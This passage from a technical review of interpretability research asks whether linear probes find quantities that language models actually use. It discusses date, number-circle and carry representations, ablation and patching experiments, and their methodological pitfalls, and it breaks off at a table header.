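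Deleting the probe subspace lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Deleting a second, four-dimensional subspace, trained at the same layer, lowered accuracy from 42% to 0% on questions held out of its training. In three other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, deleting a subspace trained in the same way lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.2 points.

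Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the two subspaces. They found the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them, then the closest pair perpendicular to the first, and so on. The angles averaged about 88 degrees.

Almost any two small subspaces of such a large space are nearly perpendicular. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 numbers, and the expected squared cosine between two random directions is 1/2,304, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees. For subspaces of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions, the expected average angle is about

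arccos √(k/d),

or 87.6 degrees for four dimensions. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the date from a direction that has no more to do with the model's calculation than a random one.

### Why the two directions can differ

Their explanation is that a probe's direction depends on the data, while the direction that does most damage depends on the network's sensitivity. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and c the covariance of each number in the state with the probed quantity. The best linear probe then points along

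Σ⁻¹c.

For the damage, let g be the gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number of the state. For small changes, and if the states vary equally in every direction, the most damaging direction is the top eigenvector of

G = the average of ggᵀ,

which is the direction along which the output is most sensitive on average. Nothing in a network's training forces these two directions to coincide.

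The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the quantity. In the example with h = (z + n, n), the formula Σ⁻¹c gives (1, −1), while the output responds only to changes along (1, 0). These directions are 45 degrees apart even though the model uses only z.

The angle can be far larger without changing this. Suppose the second number is a faint copy of the noise:

h = (z + n, n/30).

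The perfect probe now has the weights (1, −30), and its direction is 88.1 degrees from the one the model reads. Deleting it leaves 900/901 of the model's signal intact. So a model that uses the quantity for every answer could still have a nearly right angle between the probe's direction and the one it reads, and show no drop in accuracy after the ablation.

The date probe may well be a case of this kind, because the hidden states have very small components along its directions. Deleting four probe dimensions removed 3.1% of the state's length, compared with 4.1% for four random dimensions. In squared length, the probe dimensions removed only a little more than half as much as the random ones, far below the ratio of three that Jiang requires.

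### What the damaging subspace was for

Fadnavis and colleagues call the method behind their second subspace distributed alignment search. This method usually trains a subspace for patching, by looking for a part of the state that researchers can swap between two problems to produce the answer their hypothesis predicts. Fadnavis and colleagues trained their subspace for deletion instead, and the paper describes the aim of this training inconsistently.

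The pseudocode deletes a candidate subspace, computes the loss −log p (where p is the probability of the correct answer), and adjusts the subspace to reduce this loss. Followed literally, this procedure would find the four dimensions that the model can most easily do without, so deleting them should have been harmless.

The reported final losses range from about −70 to −119, but −log p can't be negative, because a probability is never greater than 1. The actual training must have used the opposite sign or some other quantity. An appendix also describes the procedure as maximising the effect of the deletion. The search therefore almost certainly looked for the four dimensions whose removal would do the most damage.

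### Does the damage prove use?

Finding a subspace whose ablation ruins the answers does not show what the subspace contains, because the search did not require it to hold the dates or the number of days between them. Such a search can also find a subspace that affects the answers through a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues' search did.

The amount of damage suggests that the deletion did more than remove information about the dates. A model that had lost the dates but still guessed evenly among 365 answers would have a loss of 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365. Deleting the trained subspace raised the loss by about 69, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 10³⁰. The model also stopped producing whole numbers.

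The trained subspace also contained 19.4% of the state's length, so deleting it removed about 20 times as much squared length as deleting a random one. But the amount removed can't be the whole explanation. Fadnavis and colleagues also deleted 50 directions that they had found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into recurring features. This removed 58% of the state's length but lowered accuracy by only 11.5 points.

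Tests on other tasks provide better evidence that the subspace is specific, because deleting it didn't break the model in general. The model gave the same correct answers to 80 addition and 80 counting questions, though its accuracy on a third set, about what remains after removing some items, fell from 37.5% to 27.5%.

But the damage depended partly on how the question was worded. With differently phrased questions about dates, the same deletion only cut accuracy by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%. The trained subspace was also more prominent at the space after a month's name and at the final word "is" than at the month names, so it may partly represent the form of the question.

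As a control, researchers could run the same search on states from which they had erased the dates. If the resulting subspace did as much damage, the damage would not be evidence that the model uses the dates stored at that layer.

The model's low accuracy is another reason for caution. It answered only 42% of the questions correctly before any deletion, and the two larger models were right only 51% of the time. The experiment therefore studies a skill that the model has only in part, and such a skill is easier to destroy than a reliable one.

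The choice of layer also matters. Fadnavis and colleagues picked the layer where the probe was most accurate, which is very early in the network. They estimated the attention heads' contribution to the answer as 0.14 in that layer and 1.90 in layer 24. At such an early layer, a date probe may mostly be detecting the words of the question. In an untrained version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, the same kind of probe still accounted for 95.6% of the variation.

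It is also unclear at which tokens they made the deletion. One passage suggests they made it only at the token before the answer, but the pseudocode doesn't specify a position. If they altered only that token, the dates remained intact at the tokens that state them, and later layers could still retrieve them from there.

### Angles do not predict the damage

Fadnavis and colleagues deleted several other four-dimensional subspaces from the same layer. The results show how little the angle reveals.

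| Deleted subspace | Average angle to the trained subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Nullspace projection | 88.1° | 0 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | none |
| Mean projection | 87.3° | 18.5 |
| Top principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Directions of greatest sensitivity | 85.3° | 5 to 6 |
| Random (average) | 87.6° | 0.04 |

The top principal components lie only about one degree closer to the trained subspace than random directions do, but deleting them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. Deleting the directions of greatest sensitivity, which lie closer still, lowered it much less. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a subspace perpendicular to the one the model reads cannot affect the output. But the proof assumes that the output depends only on the subspace the model reads, and that the states vary equally in all directions. In Gemma 2 2B, however, about a dozen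 directions contain most of the variation between the average states for different days.

Mean projection is the recommended test when a model may use a different direction from the probe. With it, the model lost nearly half of its right answers, the best sign in the study that the model uses date information at that layer. This isn't conclusive, because deleting the top principal components lowered accuracy just as much, so the drop may come from removing a lot of variation rather than the dates.

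### The same pattern in addition

Fadnavis and colleagues also report a preliminary result for single-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B. Their probe predicted its target perfectly, but deleting the probe subspace left accuracy at 100%. Deleting a subspace trained for the purpose reduced accuracy to 32%. The angle between the two subspaces was 88.1 degrees.

The experiment used only 25 sums, so the null result is compatible with a true accuracy loss of up to 11%. The probe's perfect score is also weak evidence unless it came from sums outside the training set, because a linear probe with 2,304 weights can fit almost any set of labels on 25 examples.

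The large drop also supports a different reading from theirs. Ablating the subspace trained on dates had no effect on additions, yet the same search soon found another subspace whose ablation greatly reduced accuracy on them. If such a search can find a damaging subspace for every task, finding one is only weak evidence about how the model does that task.

### Opposite conclusions from similar results

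Jiang found that a small deletion did almost no harm while a larger one did damage, and concluded that the networks had been using the quantity in directions that the small deletion missed. Fadnavis and colleagues found a similar contrast but concluded that the probe had found something irrelevant to the calculation.

Jiang chose the damaging directions because a probe could predict the quantity from them, whereas Fadnavis and colleagues chose theirs for the damage that removing them caused. Fadnavis and colleagues' protocol also doesn't include a refit check. If the day of the year was still readable after they removed the probe subspace, as parity was in nearly all of Jiang's networks, their null result doesn't show whether the model needs that information.

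Two of their other deletions were attempts at erasure, and neither lowered accuracy. For nullspace projection, four directions are probably far too few, since other experiments needed dozens or hundreds. The LEACE result is stronger evidence that the model doesn't depend on this circular code for the date, because LEACE needs only two directions to erase a sine and a cosine from the states researchers fit it on. But a model could also store the twelve months as separate categories, and removing the circle wouldn't necessarily make the months indistinguishable.

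A model that correctly counts the days between two dates has to use the dates, unless it is guessing. The null result can therefore mean only that the model doesn't need those particular directions at that layer. The inference is less certain for carries, because a model might add numbers without using them, so an experiment on carries needs the refit check even more.

### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a task in which the relevant quantities are known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets of up to 40 types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket and copy its type.

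Probes could read how many brackets were open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure (the distance). Deleting the depth directions didn't lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task, although the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting a small distance subspace also had almost no effect. Deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered accuracy substantially, so the test was sensitive enough to detect a drop.

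Sharma and colleagues then blocked the second layer's attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection instead. They conclude that the model depends on this connection and that the depth and distance directions are not necessary.

The two interventions aren't comparable, however. Blocking the connection cuts the model off from the type of the opening bracket, which it needs to answer. Depth doesn't reveal the type, but the attention head could use it to find the matching bracket, which is the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

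When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that the attention head compares to determine where it attends, they found evidence that the depth and distance directions help steer it. They accept that the attention mechanism probably uses this information, so their summary that only the connection to the opening bracket is "causally used" is too strong.

The location of the deletion may explain the null result. The probes were trained on what the paper calls the layer-2 residual stream. The model's two layers are numbered 0 and 1, which suggests that the probes read the state after both layers had run. If the directions were deleted there too, the attention head had already found the opening bracket, so removing the depth could not affect that step.

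They repeated the blocking experiment with four small transformers that had to make a verb agree with its subject. All four had the same design and solved the task with over 99% accuracy. Blocking the connection from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. In the fourth, accuracy stayed above chance, so some information about the subject must have reached the verb by another route. A researcher who had trained only the fourth could have seriously underestimated how much such networks rely on that connection.

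## Do models calculate with the number patterns that probes find?

Small networks trained only on addition calculate with the circular number patterns that researchers find in them. Large language models contain similar patterns, but the evidence that they calculate with them is less complete. Llama apparently doesn't use the circle of twelve months that probes find in it when it works out which month comes six months after August.

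Fadnavis and colleagues' date probe, which looked for the days of the year on a circle, is one of many probes for geometric patterns in how models represent numbers. Researchers have reported numbers arranged along lines, on circles and on helices, and each shape suggests a different way of calculating.

### Lines, circles and helices

When a model represents numbers on a line, its hidden state moves the same distance in the same direction each time the number goes up by 1. Lines suit estimates and comparisons but are worse for exact digits, because 15 and 16 are very close together on a line from 0 to 100, and a little noise can turn one into the other.

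A circle takes up two directions in the hidden state. The number n lies at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where T is the period, the number of steps in a full turn. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, and 7, 17 and 27 share a point. This circle holds the units digit and nothing else about the number. A circle with a period of 2 holds only whether the number is odd or even.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which tests such shapes in four stages, defines a helix as a circle with a line added. It looks like a spring, on which 7 and 17 have the same angle but lie one turn apart. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a "generalised helix" with one line and circles of several periods.

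Different shapes reported for the same model need not conflict, because each probe finds only the shape it was designed to detect. A helix combines a line and a circle, so a linear probe for n can succeed using only the line, and a probe for the position on the circle can succeed using only the circle.

### Adding 7 and 8 by rotation

On a circle with a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 ÷ 36 = 5, the sum of 7 and 8 ends in 5.

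A network stores points, not angles, and adding two points doesn't add their angles. It has to multiply their coordinates instead:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The point for 7 is (−0.31, −0.95) and the point for 8 is (0.31, −0.95). The formulas give (−1, 0), which is the point for 5.

The numbers 5, 15 and 25 share the same point on this circle, so the model needs circles with other periods to distinguish them. One way to combine the circles is to give each candidate answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/T) on the circle with period T, then add up the scores. The right answer, c = a + b, scores 1 on every circle.

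| Candidate for 7 + 8 | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 20 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 16 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 17 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

A circle with a period of 100 could in principle separate all the numbers below 100, but it barely separates neighbouring numbers. Circles with short periods separate neighbours, while those with long periods rule out answers such as 25.

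### Deleting frequencies from a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

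Each circle has a frequency k, so increasing the number by 1 moves its point k/113 of the way around the circle. The network's number vectors contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant degree, and its later parts used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues made one set of deletions in the logits. For each candidate answer, the logits over all pairs of inputs form a 113 by 113 table, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. They set chosen waves to zero and measured the loss, again the average of −log p. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it.

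They also deleted directions inside the network. The MLP layer has ten of these directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five key frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |

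Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network without its ten directions did worse than guessing. The network did no worse when Nanda and colleagues kept those directions and removed everything else. The two improvements are too small to matter, because the network gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999% in each of the first three rows.

The damage from the last deletion is weaker evidence than it seems. The weights that turn the MLP's activity into logits respond almost only to these ten directions, so deleting them was bound to ruin the answers, much as erasing parity just before the output did in Jiang's networks. The harmless deletions of other frequencies are also a weak control, because the logits contain very little of those frequencies.

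### What a predicted algorithm adds to a probe

The better evidence is that the ten directions contain the values the algorithm would compute. If the network adds by rotation, the direction for the cosine at frequency 14 should hold cos x cos y minus sin x sin y, with equal weights on the two products. Nanda and colleagues measured weights of 44.6 and 43.6. For each of the ten directions, the predicted formula accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

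A probe trained to predict the sum would not have provided this check. Its weights are fitted to the labels, so in the earlier example of 47 + 38 it could compute the carry perfectly from two copied digits. The rotation hypothesis is much more constrained. It requires products of the two inputs, which a linear probe cannot create from separate copies of them. It also predicts the logits for every pair of inputs and which parts of the network's activity are dispensable, so many different results could have contradicted it.

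Nanda and colleagues then found that 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced each of these neurons' activity with the value its formula gives, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. This shows that the formulas capture nearly everything that matters in these neurons, whereas deletion can only show that something in a neuron matters.

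Nanda and colleagues, however, identified the five frequencies from the trained network rather than predicting them from the hypothesis. Other networks learn different sets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports three to eight frequencies in the transformers it studied.

Repeating the deletion during training showed when the network began to use the key frequencies. Early on, it had memorised its training pairs and didn't use these frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss after deletion rose on the training pairs, while the ordinary loss stayed flat. The network was giving the same answers but had begun to produce them by rotation. This also shows that the deletion doesn't harm every network that gets the answers right, which is what a test of use needs.

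### Two algorithms on the same circles

Even if a network arranges numbers on circles and fails without them, it may not add by rotation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59, and both arranged the numbers on circles. One had ordinary attention and added by rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention weights, which make it harder to multiply the two inputs. It used a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

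The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On the circle with a period of 10, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 270 degrees and the midpoint of 2 and 3 is directly opposite, at 90 degrees. Both sums end in 5, and all pairs whose sum ends in 5 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each other units digit has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on to find the units digit of the sum.

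The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 0 and 5, 1 and 6, and 2 and 7 are all at the centre, although the sums end in 5, 7 and 9. More generally, the algorithm multiplies the Clock's score for each candidate by

|cos(π(a − b)/T)|,

which is 0.95 for 7 and 8 but 0 for 0 and 5. A network can compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

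To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle from the number vectors. The Pizza network then solved only 32.8% of problems, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. An overall drop in accuracy would have supported both algorithms equally, so the useful evidence is which problems the network got wrong.

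The Pizza network also had circles that it barely used. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three of its circles, accuracy was 99.7%, but it fell to 16.7% when they kept only another three. The second set was still clearly visible in the number vectors, so a probe for circles would presumably have found both sets. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the second set helped early in training and that the network later stopped relying on it.

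### Periodic patterns that come from the text

Pretrained language models are harder to study because their number patterns can come from their training text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the number tokens from 0 to 999, before any layer has processed them. The vectors had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested, including large transformers, other kinds of language model and older word vectors. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

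A model's number representations can have a peak at period 10 even if a linear probe can't read the units digit from them. Suppose a model places each number on a line at its value plus a tenth of its units digit, so that 17 is at 17.7 and 20 is at 20. These positions have a small peak at period 10. But a linear probe for the ten digits can only divide the line into ten stretches, and every digit occurs about equally often in each. The probe would be right at most 10.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Fu and colleagues prove the general result with a construction of this kind.

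The same gap appeared in practice when a transformer and an LSTM were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, yet probing it for the units digit did no better than chance. For the transformer, the probe covered 85% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy.

They also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. It still had the peaks, but probes for the units digit did no better than chance. When they instead kept realistic runs of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the probe closed 29% of the gap. Whether a probe can read the digits therefore depends partly on the nearby words and numbers, whereas the peaks depend only on how common each number is.

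Fu and colleagues unfairly name Nanda's study among those that inferred structure from peaks alone. Nanda and colleagues also checked the formulas and intervened on the network. Fu and colleagues only decoded the vectors and varied how the models were trained, so their results don't show that any model calculates with the digits decoded from its vectors.

One of their experiments suggests that a network can add without these digits. They trained transformers from scratch on sums small enough for every number to be a single token. In one training run, the network learned to add pairs it had not seen, but probes on its number vectors could not recover remainders for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When the sums had up to nine digits and the network had to write the answer in blocks of three, the probes recovered these remainders almost perfectly. In base 15, the probes worked for periods 3, 5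 and 15, so the patterns depend on the base.

### What interventions on pretrained models have targeted

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deleted Fourier components while a model was doing addition. They concluded that long-period components supply the approximate size of the answer, while short-period components supply exact properties, such as whether the answer is odd. They attribute the approximate size mainly to MLP layers and the exact properties mainly to attention layers.

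Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their generalised helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using patching, they found that the helix affects the answer, and they proposed that the models add by the Clock algorithm, which uses rotation. The patching is better evidence for the helix's effect than for the Clock algorithm, because changing a number's position on the helix should change the answer whatever method the later layers use. Showing that those layers use rotation also requires evidence about the steps between the inputs and the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this evidence by fitting helices to the outputs of attention heads, MLPs and single neurons.

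Levy and Geva (2025) used both decoding and intervention in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They argue that models use a separate circle for each digit. The circle for the units digit is the same as in the helix, but the circle for the tens digit is different. From 49 to 50, the position on a circle for the tens digit moves by 36 degrees, while the position on a circle with a period of 100 moves by only 3.6 degrees. Part of their motivation was that models' wrong answers often have one wrong digit instead of being close to the right value. A model that stored numbers only on a line should make errors that are close in value, such as 151 for 152.

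Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes for a number's value and changed models' answers by adding vectors to the hidden state. Their result is also compatible with a helical representation, since moving along the helix's axis changes the number's size. It doesn't show that the model represents numbers only along a line, or that the line supplies the exact digits.

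### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent test, examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. It found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it does for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found the months on a circle with a period of 12, but the model does not get its answer by turning that circle six steps.

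The model's mistakes already suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating around a circle. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when the count had to pass December. If it were rotating around a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than any other.

Decoding gave a second clue. At the token that names the month, a probe found the circle of months across many layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, the probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although patching showed that the answer was already there by layer 18.

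For the patching, Feucht and colleagues found the subspaces with standard distributed alignment search. Swapping the starting month, weekday or hour, or the number of steps, just before layer 18's MLP gave the predicted result in 93% to 99% of test pairs. Just after the MLP, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the answer. That MLP therefore seems to do much of the adding.

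In the decisive experiment, Feucht and colleagues patched states between prompts about months and prompts about ordinary addition. When they inserted the state from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model wrote 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such patches produced the predicted sum or the sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Month prompts whose answer was September gave 9 or 21, depending on the sum. A state that held only a position on a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished 9 from 21. In the other direction, patching in the state from "6+8=" made the model answer "February", and patches like this worked at least 40% of the time for each kind of question. The researchers had fitted each subspace to one task alone, so the fitting did not force swaps between tasks to work.

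The weekday results are messier. Patched sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5, so Feucht and colleagues adjusted their predictions to match. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

They also trained probes on ordinary sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and used them to move the state towards a different total in all four tasks. On average this changed the answer as predicted, even for months and weekdays, which the probes had not been trained on. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the method failed on some prompts. The result shows that later layers respond to large changes along these directions, which is weaker evidence about how those layers normally work.

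### Deleting 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues zeroed the activity of 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, rather than deleting the directions their probes found. They chose neurons whose output weights lay largely within the subspace that carries the answer to ordinary sums. In a separate test, they zeroed all the other neurons in the layer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons deleted | All other neurons in the layer deleted | Guessing |
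|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Deleting the other 99.8% of the layer did far less damage than deleting the 28 selected neurons, even though that is a much harsher comparison than deleting 28 random neurons. Some harm to addition was expected, since the researchers chose the neurons for their connection to its answers. The losses on the other tasks are more informative, and accuracy also fell when the researchers reworded the questions. The model still scored well above chance on every task, so other parts of it must contribute to the sum.

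Reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity reduced accuracy on addition to 3%, a larger drop than deleting them caused. The neurons' activity varies between positive and negative values as the sum changes, so deleting them by setting it to zero keeps it within its usual range, while reversing its sign pushes the model toward wrong answers. Canby and colleagues found a similar difference between deleting grammatical number and switching it.

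The deletion doesn't show whether the model needs the circle of months, because Feucht and colleagues never removed the circle from the month's own token, where it could help the model look up that August is number 8. They do show that the model does the addition elsewhere and in another form. Something similar might explain why Fadnavis and colleagues could delete a circle of dates with almost no effect, but they used different models and a different task, finding the distance between two dates.

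### Circles or a collection of narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues have proposed a rival account in which models don't follow a general method for addition. According to the summary in *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer recognise patterns in the problem and together form a "bag of heuristics". For 7 + 8, one neuron might respond to two numbers between 5 and 9 and favour answers from 10 to 18. Another might respond to one odd and one even number and favour odd answers, and a third might favour answers that end in 5. The only answer that all three favour is 15. Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by deleting neurons whose rules matched a given problem.

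This account is hard to separate from the circles by looking at one neuron at a time. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron whose two inputs respond to an hour that is a multiple of five and to a number of hours that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five, which is as narrow a rule as any in the bag. A neuron with a period of 100 that responds to sums around 30 looks just like a rule for answers between 10 and 50 unless someone tests it on sums above 100.

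The two accounts differ in how the neurons fit together. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up like arrows, and the total points roughly to the correct position on the circle. We wouldn't expect this order from a loose collection of rules. When Feucht and colleagues deleted only the two neurons for odd and even, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as the circle account predicts. But a loose collection of rules would make the same mistake if it lost its odd-or-even rules, so this deletion can't distinguish between the accounts.

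The stray answer of 114 is better evidence for the circles. It differs from 14 by 100, which is a multiple of every period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), so the two numbers have the same position on every circle. A state that held only those positions would be identical for both. A rule that favours answers between 10 and 20 would support 14 but not 114. But rules about the last two digits could also produce both answers, and the 28 neurons don't account for the whole calculation. When Feucht and colleagues kept only these neurons in the layer, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers. They suspect that their selection missed neurons with long periods, but leaving out neurons that respond to ranges of large numbers would cause the same errors.

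Nanda and colleagues were able to settle the question in their small network by replacing neurons with the formulas they would follow if the network calculated by rotation. The same replacement in Llama would be a stronger test than deleting more neurons, because deletion damages the model whether or not it calculates by rotation.

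## Does the deleted direction belong to the quantity that was probed?

The deleted direction may belong partly or entirely to a quantity related to the one the researchers probed, even if the deletion passes the refit check and does far more damage than random deletions.

Separating the probed quantity from related ones is harder in mathematics than in grammar. Canby and colleagues could train their probes on sentences in which the subject was singular or plural regardless of whether another noun was. In a sum, the operands determine every other quantity, so researchers can't change the carry in 47 + 38 without changing a units digit.

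### A deletion that passes every check

In the imagined layer from earlier, which stores only the two units digits, a and b, a probe along a + b predicts the carry perfectly. Deleting that direction leaves only the difference, a − b. For 7 and 8 the difference is −1, as it is for all nine pairs from 0 and 1 up to 8 and 9. Five of these pairs produce no carry and four produce one. Every odd difference has one more pair without a carry than with one, and every even difference has equal numbers of both. No probe of any kind can therefore do better than always guessing "no carry", which is right 55% of the time.

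The deletion passes the refit check, even with a non-linear probe. The model's accuracy collapses because its later layers need the two digits. The deletion also passes a random control, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions barely affect how those digits are encoded. The layer never held a carry separate from the digits, but a researcher would conclude from these results that the model uses a carry stored there. A better erasure method wouldn't help. The class means with and without a carry differ along the same direction, so mean projection and LEACE would delete it too.

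The mistake shows in the units digit of the answer. Deleting only a carry would leave the 5 in 85 unchanged, but even the best possible guess from a − b gets the units digit of the sum right only 28% of the time.

### A stored carry that the model does not use

Even if a layer stores the carry separately, the probe may also use other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for a case that should favour the probe. In this case, the hidden state keeps the probed property and everything else in separate numbers, and the property's numbers are enough for perfect accuracy. A probe trained to find the widest gap between two groups still gives weight to the other numbers if they help separate the states nearest the boundary.

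For example, suppose a layer stores the carry as 1 or −1, followed by the total of the units digits minus 9.5:

h = (carry, a + b − 9.5).

The closest states from opposite groups are (−1, −0.5), for a total of 9, and (1, 0.5), for a total of 10. The widest gap between the groups lies along the line joining these two states, so the probe's weights point along (2, 1), although weights along (1, 0) would also classify every state correctly. Deleting the direction (2, 1) turns both states into (0, 0). When the model adds 7 and 8, the deletion lowers the second number from 5.5 to 4. If the later layers calculate the answer from the second number alone, they will make mistakes even though they never used the stored carry.

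In experiments on four datasets, Kumar, Tan and Sharma applied nullspace projection to classifiers that didn't use an unwanted property. Afterwards, the classifiers either used the property or had become less accurate at their own task. The method removed more of the useful information when the property correlated more strongly with the task. They name amnesic probing as one of the methods affected by this problem.

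In arithmetic, some of this damage is unavoidable. Over all 100 pairs of units digits, the first digit averages 6.3 when there is a carry and 3 when there isn't. Linear erasure has to make the average hidden state the same in both groups, which also shifts the stored digits. Researchers can choose problems whose digits are more similar across the two groups, but the two digits always add up to at least 10 with a carry and at most 9 without one. If linear probes can read the values of both digits from a layer, no method can completely erase the carry from that layer without changing the digits.

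### Four verdicts instead of one

Kumar and colleagues, in the 2026 study that fitted helices and other shapes to number representations, tried to measure how often a shape belongs to a related quantity. They gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B additions and multiplications with operands from 0 to 99. They kept only the problems each model answered correctly, from 77% of the additions for Pythia to nearly all of them for Llama. They examined the hidden state at the "=" just before the answer, in five layers of each model.

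They tested 108 quantities, including digits, carries, column sums and simple properties such as whether the answer is odd. They repeated the analysis with unaltered states, with states rescaled to length one, and with states from which they had removed the output direction of the answer's token. Each case combines one quantity, model, layer and version of the states, and can receive four verdicts:

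1. **Decodability:** they average the hidden states for each value of the quantity and keep the directions along which these averages differ more than they would if the values were shuffled. These directions form the probe subspace.
2. **Shape:** they fit lines, circles, helices and other shapes to the states inside the probe subspace, and compare the best one with a smooth curve that has no repeating pattern.
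3. **Ownership:** they delete the probe subspaces of related quantities, which they listed in advance, and fit the shape again.
4. **Causal use:** they apply mean ablation and patching to the probe subspace and to the directions the shape occupies, and compare the change in the answer's logit with the change from random subspaces of the same size.

With unaltered states, 89% of 1,620 cases were decodable, but a case could count as decodable even if the probe didn't predict the quantity accurately on new problems. The probe subspaces for different quantities also overlapped heavily. About 80% of pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication were more closely aligned than chance would explain. The best-fitting shape was nearly always a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes as the number grows) or a torus (which combines two circles).

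### Testing ownership with 23 × 17

The product 23 × 17 = 391 ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. The same 21 determines the carry, 2, so a probe for the last digit of the answer might be detecting the 21 instead.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues deleted the probe subspaces of both operands, their units digits, the units product (21) and the carry. They then fitted the last digit's shape to what remained. They call a shape "owned" if the evidence for it relative to the smooth curve grows after the deletion, and "inherited" if it doesn't. The shape of the answer's last digit was inherited in all 30 cases with a verdict. Of all 1,330 shapes with a verdict, 81% were inherited.

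| Kind of quantity | Verdicts | Owned |
|---|---|---|
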